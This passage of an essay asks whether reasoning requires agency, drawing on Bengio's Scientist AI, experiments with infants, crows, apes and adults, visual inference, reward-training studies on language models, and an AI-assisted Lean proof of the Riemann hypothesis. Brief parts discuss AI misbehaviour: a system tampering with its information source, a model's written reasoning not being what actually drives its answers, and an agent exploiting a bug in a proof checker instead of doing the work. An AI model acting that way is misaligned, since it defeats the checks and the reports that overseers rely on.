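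Bengio and colleagues also describe how Scientist AI could choose experiments for people to do, favouring those likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose the street is wet and the system rates rain and street cleaning as equally likely explanations. It can calculate that looking at the roofs would provide one bit of information, because only rain would have wet them, and that touching the road would provide none, because the road is wet either way. The system needn't be able to carry out either experiment itself, and people could refuse to do one that seemed dangerous.

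Choosing experiments is closer to agency than answering questions is, because the choice affects what people do. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system that valued information might try to tamper with its source, and they want to exclude such tampering from the experiments the system considers. They add that if the system uses tools, such as a database, any part that learns to choose between them should aim only at better predictions. These rules limit the system's aims, but it still has to make choices, so critics are right that a working scientist needs some of what agents have.

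### The work in 2026

In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world was demanding and building agents. He said he could have explained the idea better, and that his next step after the predictor was an agentic Scientist AI. An honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and an agent can use those estimates to decide what to do. He believes similar mathematics can show that such an agent would be safe.

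Wiblin doubted that the approach would produce more capable AI, because if it did, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition made the companies focus on small improvements to their existing systems. The companies' lack of interest is therefore only weak evidence against the idea. But there was no full-scale Scientist AI to provide evidence for it either. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system to match the leading models would cost billions.

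The mathematics followed in July in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The paper says that this case covers hidden goals in the predictor but not the safety of agents that people build on top of it. It also leaves some of the engineering open. For example, it specifies what the step that separates facts from people's claims has to achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

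LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and separate software would block the action if the chance was too high. The predictor would have to reason well about what agents do, but it wouldn't have to investigate anything or choose a goal. This use is probably the fairest early test of whether a system can reason well about actions without being an agent, because the predictor would have to keep up with agents that are free to explore.

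## Experiments on reasoning in infants, animals and adults

Engineers can try to build a reasoner without goals, but psychologists can only study existing creatures. Their experiments can show whether a creature draws conclusions without language, deliberate thought, or awareness of one of its premises. Researchers typically set up a situation in which a creature would behave differently if it made a certain inference. Other researchers then look for a simpler process that would produce the same behaviour.

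### Infants and the lamp

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-old infants watch a woman turn on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants could play with the lamp themselves. Nine of the 13 who had seen her with free hands touched the lamp with their heads, but only 3 of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket did.

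Gergely and his colleagues concluded that the infants had considered why she used her head. In *Who is a Reasoner?*, Levy roughly reconstructs the infants' reasoning: she used her head, she would have used her hand if she could, so you must have to use your head. When she was holding the blanket, the infants could see she had no choice, so they had no reason to copy her.

The sample was so small that if two of the nine infants hadn't used their heads, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, got the same result with new infants, but they thought the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket up to her neck might simply have distracted the infants from what she did with her head. To test this, they had the woman wear the blanket during five minutes of play beforehand,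 so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were still occupied when she turned on the lamp, but now 11 of 15 infants copied her, about the same proportion as when her hands were free.

This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, since these infants had even more time to notice that she couldn't use her hands. The evidence that distraction explains the effect is weaker. When Beisert and colleagues left the woman's hands free but put two bright red smiley faces on the table, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which was not significantly fewer than without the faces. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 infants in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction* (2017) and found that they looked at the head movement about equally in both conditions. But those infants didn't copy selectively either, so there was no effect for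 distraction to explain.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe another explanation, from Markus Paulus and colleagues. An infant who leans over to touch a lamp with her head puts her hands on the table for balance. Infants may find it easier to copy someone whose posture is the one they would use themselves, and the woman's hands were on the table only when they were free. In one of Paulus's experiments, the woman's hands were occupied because each rested on a ball on the table, but the infants still copied her often. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that Paulus's results had other possible explanations.

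Two of the original researchers later changed their minds. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely admit that the original explanation was almost impossible to refute, because it could account for either result. Infants who didn't copy the head movement had supposedly seen that it was inefficient for them, and infants who did had supposedly assumed there was a good reason for it. Their new view is that infants copy an odd action when an adult seems to be teaching them something. In an experiment with 69 infants, the woman either made eye contact and called the infant by name, or turned on the lamp without looking at the infant. The infants copied her more when her hands were free than when they were occupied, but only if she had been communicating with them.

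This might explain why Heimann and colleagues found no difference in two studies with 63 children, since their demonstrators gave few such cues. It doesn't explain why Beisert's infants, once used to the blanket, copied a woman whose hands were occupied. Distraction, however, doesn't explain why communication mattered in Király's experiment. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model’s constraints*, did observe selective copying in 82 infants, but *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, a follow-up with 293 children aged 18 to 36 months, found that it weakened with age. If selective copying depended only on reasoning ability, it should strengthen with age, though older children may have more social reasons to copy people. Overall, the lamp experiments are weak evidence that infants reason about other people's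 reasons.

### Ruling out an alternative before learning to talk

In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues tested a simpler inference, called a disjunctive syllogism. If something is either A or B, and it isn't A, then it's B. The researchers showed 12- and 19-month-olds short films of two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll. A screen hid both objects, and then a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, so the infants couldn't know which object was in the cup. Then the screen dropped and revealed the umbrella, which meant the cup had to contain the doll.

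In half of the films the cup contained the doll, and in the other half it contained another umbrella, which was impossible. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 24 older infants looked at the umbrella in the cup for 10.5 seconds on average, and at the doll for 7.7. For the 24 younger ones, the averages were 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

A second version tested whether the infants were just reacting to seeing the same thing twice in a row. The umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and the infants never saw what was in the cup. Then either the umbrella came out again, as it should, or the doll came out, though it was supposed to be in the cup. Infants who were reacting to repetition should have looked longer at the umbrella, but both age groups looked longer at the doll.

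The researchers also looked for signs of an inference when the infants could first make one. They compared these films with others in which the infants had already seen which object went into the cup, so they didn't need to infer it. When an inference was needed, the infants' pupils dilated more, and they shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup in 71% of trials instead of 50%. Thirty adults who watched similar films showed the same signs, but faster.

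Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, think the infants may only have been tracking objects. Suppose an infant remembers one object in the cup and one behind the screen. When the umbrella comes out from behind the screen, she updates her picture of the scene, which leaves only the cup for the doll. She could do this without representing "or" or "not". They also point out that the shift in gaze was not significant for the 12-month-olds alone, and say the researchers should have registered specific predictions in advance, because such data can be analysed in many ways.

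The object-tracking explanation is plausible, but the infant would still be making an inference, because she starts with information about the umbrella and ends up with information about the doll, which she hasn't seen in the cup. By Lawrence and Maasch's definition, this is reasoning whether or not she uses logical concepts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a rule of logic and states structured like sentences, so for them, whether the infant is reasoning depends on which explanation is right. The disagreement between Cesana-Arlotti and Jasbi is therefore about what kind of process the infants use, not whether they are agents.

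Later experiments gave mixed results. In the four experiments of *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti and two co-workers found that infants could use what they had worked out about a hidden object to learn which object someone preferred. This suggests that infants can use the conclusion for other purposes, as you would expect if they had really drawn one. But other researchers, using two different tasks, found that infants failed to reason by exclusion at 15 months, had mixed success at 17 months, and succeeded reliably only at 20 months. *A Continuity in Logical Development* investigates whether toddlers eliminate options in the same way whatever their reason for rejecting them, as adults can with the word "not". It uses eye movements, treating a second look at the option a toddler is about to reject as a sign of elimination.

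### A crow that bent a wire

Levy's other experimental example is a crow called Betty. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik tested whether two captive crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the other crow took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and got the food. The researchers then gave her only straight wire, and she made a hook in nine of ten later trials, according to *Smart Crows!* (2003). She had no training with wire or similar materials.

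Betty may have worked out that a hook would lift the bucket, that the wire wasn't a hook, and that she could make it into one. But she might also have found the solution by luck and then repeated it, so repeated success by one bird isn't much evidence of reasoning. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) reports a follow-up experiment with strips of aluminium. Betty had to bend some strips and straighten others before they would work, so she couldn't succeed just by repeating the movements she had used on the wire. She found new ways to bend the strips and usually straightened them when she had to. But she sometimes tried the unsuitable strip first, which makes it less likely that she had planned everything in advance.

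In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild New Caledonian crows bend tools too. Science News' *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick* describes their tests with 18 wild-caught crows. The results raised the possibility that Betty had bent twigs before she came to the laboratory, and so applied a familiar technique to a new material instead of inventing one. An inherited tendency to bend sticks could also have helped.

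This weakens the case for a sudden insight, but Betty may still have made an inference. A carpenter who has bent wood before may have to work out that bending a piece of metal would solve a problem. According to the University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt ‘clever crow’ rethink*, a team led by Nathan Emery repeated the experiment in 2009 with rooks, which aren't known to use tools for foraging in the wild, and the rooks also bent wire into hooks. So natural twig-bending can't fully explain the behaviour in every bird, though the rooks might have learned by trial and error.

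Whichever explanation is correct, Betty's goal was to get the food, and she kept changing what she did until she got it. Her behaviour is better evidence of minimal agency than of reasoning.

### Finding food by exclusion

Researchers can test a specific inference in apes over many repeated trials. In the simplest task, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and shows the ape that one cup is empty. The ape usually picks the other. It could be using a disjunctive syllogism or just avoiding the empty cup.

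A harder task uses four cups in two pairs, with one piece of food in each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain food, while each cup in the other pair has a 50% chance of containing it. An ape that only avoided the empty cup would pick at random from the remaining three, so it would choose a cup from the other pair about 67% of the time.

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey describe another way to do fairly well without understanding possibilities. They suggest that young children and other animals guess where each piece of food is and treat the guess as a fact. If the experimenter shows that a guess was wrong, they guess the other cup in that pair instead. They then trust both guesses equally, even though only one has to be right, so they would choose from the other pair half of the time. A creature that recognised what must be true would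 never do that. Three-year-old children pick the certain cup more often than this predicts, but younger children generally don't.

Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, tested 19 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. In one version the experimenter removed a cup, and in the other the ape chose one cup and then another. If the first cup contained food, the ape should switch to the other pair, because the remaining cup in the first pair must be empty. When the experimenter removed the first cup, the apes switched 60% of the time if it was empty and 69% if it held food, a small difference in the right direction.

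One young orangutan did much better in the version with two choices. She switched only 8% of the time after finding an empty cup, but 89% after finding food. She did this from the first session, so she hadn't slowly learned it during the experiment. But she could have been following a simple rule of staying with a pair after finding nothing and switching after finding food.

In their second experiment, Jones and Call tested this by sometimes hiding both pieces of food in the same pair. In those trials, an ape that found food should stay with that pair, so the simple rule would give the wrong answer. They tested the nine apes that had done best in some part of the first experiment, and six chimpanzees from another zoo. The apes paid some attention to where the food had gone, but in the ordinary trials they no longer switched more often after finding food than after finding an empty cup. The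 orangutan also made some of the mistakes that the simple rule would produce.

Jones and Call found no evidence that apes can apply the inference flexibly. They don't think this proves that apes can't reason, since mixing the two kinds of trial may have overloaded the apes, and an ape that reasoned at first might have adopted the rule to save effort. In an earlier experiment of theirs, chimpanzees chose one of two cups and then saw what was in the other. They became more willing to give up their choice for a smaller, certain reward if they saw food in the other cup. Avoiding an empty cup can't explain this, because the apes were reconsidering a cup they had already picked.

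Some birds may do better. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a four-cup test given to an African grey parrot called Griffin. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues designed the test to answer the objection that animals may conclude only that a cup might contain food, not that it must. Griffin succeeded, but he was only one bird, and people had trained him for years.

The apes' failures also show that minimal agency doesn't require mastery of disjunctive syllogism. An ape that reaches for a cup wants the food and is guided by what it has seen, so it has minimal agency even if it can't work out which cup is certain to have food. The failures don't show that an agent could do without reasoning altogether, because finding food at all may require other inferences.

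### Premises that people don't notice

Unlike infants and apes, adults can report whether they are reasoning consciously, so they are better subjects for testing whether inference requires conscious control. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Deduction without awareness*, the experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite as evidence for unconscious inference.

Each participant read a conditional, such as "if there is a 3, then there is an 8". The second premise, "there is a 3", appeared too briefly for most people to notice. Then a number appeared, and the participant had to say whether it was odd or even. People answered faster if the number was the one that followed from the two premises, here 8. When the second premise was "there is an 8" instead, they were not faster for 3.

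Another possible explanation is that reading the conditional linked 3 with 8. Some associations run mainly in one direction, as when the start of a tune brings the rest to mind. Reverberi and colleagues tested this with sentences that ordered two items without a conditional, such as "a before b", and these didn't produce the effect. This makes association less likely, though a conditional may create a stronger link than other sentences do. The effect also didn't appear for a disjunctive syllogism, so the experiment doesn't show that people make every simple inference unconsciously.

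If the result is right, people drew a conclusion without meaning to. They were trying to classify a number, not to find out what followed from the premises, and they couldn't have deliberately used a premise they hadn't noticed. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people make every inference in pursuit of an aim. Boghossian could consistently answer that he isn't interested in this sort of inference, because nobody is responsible for it. But the experiment would still show that a step with the same logical form can happen without the control he requires.

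In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one of each participant's eyes and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which kept the participant unaware of the sum for up to two seconds. Participants then read a number aloud, and were slightly faster if it was the answer, here 2. This would be remarkable, because the sum takes two steps, and the person has to keep the first result in mind for the second step.

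In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2018), Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data. They found generally weak evidence for an effect, and no support for the original claim that it occurred for subtraction but not for addition. They also pointed to a failed attempt to replicate the results, and concluded that the evidence for unconscious arithmetic was inconclusive.

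David Shanks has identified a more general problem with experiments like this. Researchers often test whether participants could see the hidden material, and keep only those who did no better than chance. But some people who can see the material score that low by bad luck. For example, someone who gets 70% of the questions right on average has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right on a ten-question test. An effect that seems unconscious may come partly from such people. Reverberi and colleagues also selected participants with an awareness test in one of their experiments, so their result needs the same caution. It is still better evidence than Sklar's, because the task requires only one step and the experiments include more informative comparisons.

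### What all the subjects have in common

These experiments can separate inference from conscious, deliberate control, most directly in adults, who can say what they noticed and what they were trying to do. None of the experiments can separate inference from minimal agency, because every subject had goals. The infants wanted to play with the lamp, the crow and the apes wanted food, and the adults wanted to do what the experimenter had asked.

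A better experiment of the same kind wouldn't remove this limit. To find out what a whole creature has concluded, researchers usually need it to choose or search for something, and a creature with no goals would do neither. Some measures, such as the widening of an infant's pupils, don't depend on choice, but the infant still has goals, such as reaching a toy or finding her parents. Evolution has not produced animals that only draw conclusions, since such an animal would gain nothing from its conclusions and would soon starve.

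Even a person who has lost all motivation after a brain injury wouldn't be a clear case of reasoning without goals. If they answered questions, it would be hard to deny that they had the goal of answering. If they did nothing, it would be hard to tell whether they were reasoning, and even brain scans that revealed an inference wouldn't show that the person had no goals left.

The remaining possibility is that part of an animal draws conclusions without having goals of its own, even though the animal has many. The visual system is the best-known candidate.

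### Inference in the visual system

In his handbook of optics in the 1860s, Hermann von Helmholtz developed the idea that vision involves unconscious inferences. In one of his examples, if you close your eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one of them, you see a patch of light on the side near your nose. The pressure stimulates nerves at the outer edge of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Light that reaches those nerves normally comes from the nose side, so that is where the light appears to be. Helmholtz compared this to an argument. Whenever these nerves have been active, there has been a light on the nose side. They are active now, so there is a light on the nose side. The conclusion is false, but it would be reasonable if you had only this evidence.

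Vision scientists now often describe such processes in terms of probability. A picture of a grey disc that is lighter at the top than at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, because both would produce the same image. Suppose the visual system treats light from above as nine times as likely as light from below, and bumps and dents as equally common. The probability that the disc is a bump is then 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, and you see a bump. If you turn the picture upside down, the same calculation favours a dent, which is what most people see.

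People call the process an inference because it reaches a conclusion about shape that depends on both an image and an assumption about light. That reason holds even if the brain doesn't literally do this division. The assumption can also respond to evidence. Wendy Adams and colleagues (2004) let people touch shapes that fitted a different direction of light, and this changed which shaded discs they later saw as bumps, which you would not expect from a fixed reflex.

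The process also seems to have no goal of its own. It favours bumps over dents only when the image and the assumption require it, and it does nothing to bring either about. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the brains of anaesthetised cats and discovered much of what is known about how the brain detects edges. The cells combined signals from the eye and responded to lines at particular angles, while the cats weren't pursuing anything. Detecting a line is much simpler than working out a shape, but the recordings show that some visual processing continues when the animal's goals are inactive.

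If visual processing is reasoning, and the visual system is what does it, then something that isn't an agent can reason. Both conditions are in dispute. Kornblith's definition would probably include visual processing, since visual states interact because of what they represent. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would exclude it because it follows no rule of logic, and Boghossian because you can't control it. Helmholtz stressed that knowing better doesn't change what you see. The patch of light still appears near your nose even when you know that your finger is causing it. Ordinary beliefs usually change when you know better, which is a good reason to think that visual inference differs from the inference about wet streets. But this difference doesn't show that only one of them is reasoning, since people also hold on to ordinary beliefs against the evidence.

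The second condition is just as important. Someone could accept that vision involves reasoning but say that the person reasons using their visual system, as a person walks using their legs. The reasoner would then still be an agent. Rejecting this view requires attributing the conclusion to the visual system itself, and it is unclear what experiment could justify that. Researchers can find out what information the system uses, whether it responds to evidence, and whether it continues under anaesthetic. But they would need to settle what reasoning is, and what can do it, before any of these findings could count as evidence of reasoning without an agent.

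## What AI systems show about reasoning and goal-directed action

It is easier to check whether a language model can reason without goals than whether an animal can, because engineers build language models in stages and researchers can test the system after each one. Psychologists can't remove an animal's goals to see whether it still reasons.

### From predicting text to using tools

Engineers first train a model to predict text. Given "It rained last night, so the streets are", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage continues with "wet" and the model gave that a probability of 20%, the training program slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make "wet" more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's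 probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The next stage is reward training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes solutions that score above the average for that problem more probable and those below it less probable. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

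Finally, engineers can put the model in a loop with tools, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Ordinary software, called the runtime, gives the model a user's goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search for last night's weather. The runtime carries out the search, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches a stopping condition. With the same weights, the model can answer one question about wet streets or work on a task for hours, depending on the software around it.

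The system in the loop has minimal agency because it has a goal, keeps track of the situation in its text, and uses that text to act on the goal. But this agency belongs to the model and the runtime together, just as a predictor connected to Pettit's robot becomes part of an agent.

Agency might appear earlier, since a reward-trained model tends towards correct answers and often goes back to check its work. As with the maze program, this depends on whether adding to its own text counts as acting. The case for agency is weaker in a base model, which will generate an argument that the streets are wet or that they are dry, depending on how the text begins.

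### Whether reward training creates reasoning

If models could reason only after reward training, reasoning would appear at the same stage as the first signs of a goal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reward training. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

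Allowing more attempts can change which of two models does better. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reward training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model does better, averaging 30% instead of 6%. But in 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98¹²⁸), which the trained model never solves.

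In all of Yue and colleagues' tests, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Some right answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them.

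They concluded that reward training makes a model more likely to produce good solutions it could already produce occasionally. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, enabled it to produce new ones. They acknowledge that a program typing random tokens would also solve everything eventually, but not in 128 attempts. So these results are good evidence that if the trained models reason, base models sometimes do too.

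Reward training can achieve more on unfamiliar problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured patterns. They created new puzzles and a new programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen them before. A small model failed on all 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reward training didn't help because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave the model partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The model hardly ever succeeded for about 450 more training steps, then improved suddenly and eventually could solve the whole set.

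Even if this model could already carry out the elementary steps, it would be strange to say that it could solve the puzzles. But the new ability had limits. On a different set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but did badly when a problem needed an unusual kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) help explain why the two groups got different results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The first stage of training used problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reward training never increased the share of these problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. But when the researchers rewarded models on problems with 11 to 14 operations,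 which they could solve only occasionally, the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

Reward training still depended on the first stage. It helped models solve problems with a new kind of story only if about 1% of the first-stage data had included simple examples of that kind, and 0.1% was not enough. This suggests that reward training can combine steps a model has already learned into longer solutions, but can't easily teach new ones.

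Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that three families of models improved both when given one attempt and when given 256. But the method also used a teacher's guidance, which may have supplied the new patterns.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81, compared with 77 before training. It solved five that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved. If each of those six had been equally likely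 to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. The improvement came mainly from how the model used what it found, not from what it searched for. Rewarding the model for acting successfully seems to have improved its reasoning more than its choice of actions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked how many of a model's choices reward training has to change. They ran a base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the solution, except where the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. There, the trained model's token went into the text instead. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10% to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's 19.3%. A larger run with the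 same models gave these results:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The mixture solved more problems than the trained model did, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own score suggests. But each borrowed token also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, so the 4% figure understates the influence of these tokens.

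Models seem to learn most of the steps of reasoning by predicting text, while reward training helps them choose between those steps and sometimes combine them in new ways. A model therefore probably does not need rewards for success before it can reason at all.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

These studies treat a correct chain of thought as a sign of reasoning. But a model might write a good argument that played no part in producing its answer. The argument then couldn't be the reason for the answer, so it would fail Boghossian's basing requirement.

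You can test whether the text a model writes while reasoning affects its answers by changing that text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this with a base model and found that its answers clearly depended on the text. Reward-trained models often start with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word raised its accuracy from 10% to 13.2%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking something, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

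This isn't enough for basing. "Alright" affected the answers, but it isn't a reason to believe any of them, just as seeing Aline wasn't your reason for believing that your shirt was stained. A better test of basing would be to change a premise and see whether the conclusion changes to match. Some borrowed tokens come closer. In one successful solution, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and the borrowed "Wait" introduced a warning about counting some cases twice. If a later step corrects the total because of that warning, the warning is at least a plausible part of the reason for the answer.

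Other evidence suggests that a model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning. In the study mentioned earlier in connection with reasoning zombies, removing half of the thinking steps barely affected performance. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also cites work in which researchers changed the content of a chain of thought without changing the basis for the answer. Whether the answer depends on the text probably varies with the model and the problem. A model may need written steps for a long calculation but not for an easy sum.

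Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to prevent this, because a right answer earns the same reward whatever the text contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct steps as well improved the models' written solutions, but even a perfect set of steps could be a rationalisation.

If a chain of thought is unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't base its answer on that text, you can't learn the model's reasoning by reading it. But the model may still have reasoned in its internal calculations. People also give reasons that weren't their real ones, and in Siegel's pizza example, you reach a conclusion without knowing why.

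### Where performance breaks down

Failures can also give clues about how a system works. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that models have trouble tracking information that changes. If you tell a model that a meeting is on Monday, then move it to Tuesday and later to Friday, the earlier days interfere with its recall of the latest one much more than they would with a person's. Models also tend to stick to a familiar pattern when the rules change, and small changes in wording can make them answer incorrectly about what somebody else believes.

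Many of these results come from models that are several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. People also make some of the same mistakes. Like models, they do worse on unfamiliar subject matter and favour information that fits what came before. If these mistakes showed that models don't reason, they would also show that people don't.

The survey's explanations for the failures bear more directly on agency. Some researchers blame learning passively from text, since children develop memory and self-control while pursuing goals in the world. But the survey also lists causes that have little to do with a lack of goals, including the way models distribute attention over a text, biases in human writing, and training on the preferences of biased human raters. To find out how much passive learning matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping these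 other factors the same.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper.

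The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself and not a similar statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step.

Alpöge and Claude did different parts of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes choosing two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them. Claude then supplied many of the key steps, including a surprising suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

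Who reasoned, and who was an agent, depends on the definition:

| | Alpöge | Claude | Lean's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Boghossian) | yes | no | no |
| Reasoning (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | yes | unclear | yes |
| Reasoning (Lawrence and Maasch) | yes | probably | yes |
| Reasoning (Nwadike and colleagues) | yes | probably | doubtful |
| Minimal agency | yes | yes, with its runtime | no |
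| Intentional agency | yes | disputed | no |
| Responsible agency | yes | probably not | no |

Claude couldn't have recalled the proof from its training data, because nobody had written one. This makes it much harder to regard Claude as a reasoning zombie, although it doesn't show what rules Claude applied internally. Claude presumably worked in a loop with tools, since it is hard to see how anyone could write 17 million lines of working code without repeatedly running and correcting them. If it did, it had at least minimal agency, so it isn't a good example of reasoning without agency.

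Lean's checker is a better candidate for reasoning without agency. Like other theorem provers, it fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, and it doesn't steer towards accepting or rejecting the proof. Nwadike and colleagues might not call this reasoning, because Alpöge and Claude had already done the search for the proof.

People rely on this lack of goals. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls people worrying that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean to exploit instead of writing the proof. He had never seen an agent do this unasked, but such worries were part of why he built a new checker, con-leche. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision and proved that it is consistent if set theory is. So an agent wrote one of the checkers, but that doesn't make the checker an agent, any more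 than Pettit's robot is an engineer.

Alpöge clearly reasoned about his part of the proof, but it is less clear that he inferred the Riemann hypothesis from the proof's premises. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of the proof. Most people who now believe the hypothesis infer it from the fact that reliable checkers accepted the proof, which is a different and much shorter argument.

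This is awkward for the Taking Condition. The condition suggests that nobody has inferred Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic. It also suggests that nobody has yet inferred the Riemann hypothesis from its full proof, even though the proof exists and every step has been checked. Boghossian can accept this, given his interest in responsibility. But an explanation of how anyone got from the axioms to the theorem has to include steps that no person took.

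Responsibility for the proof still lies with people. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, which says that credit and responsibility should stay with humans. David Holmes, who helped to write it, points out that authorship used to combine things such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by mistakes. Claude can do some of these, and Anthropic has listed it as the author of some papers. But having an idea doesn't make you answerable for it, so mathematicians can credit Claude with steps of the proof without treating it as a responsible agent.

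### Prediction and control

In the Riemann case, the system that found new steps was probably also acting, by running code and learning from the errors. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* provides material for a more general argument that useful reasoning and action belong together. It begins with how the brain evolved. Even a bacterium, which has no nervous system, adjusts its movements to find food. Animals later evolved the ability to predict, which helped them choose better actions, and the results of those actions keep correcting their predictions.

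Engineers build AI agents in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict, then add control through a runtime that determines what is kept in the model's memory, which tools it may use and when it stops. The paper calls the boundary between the model and the runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body.

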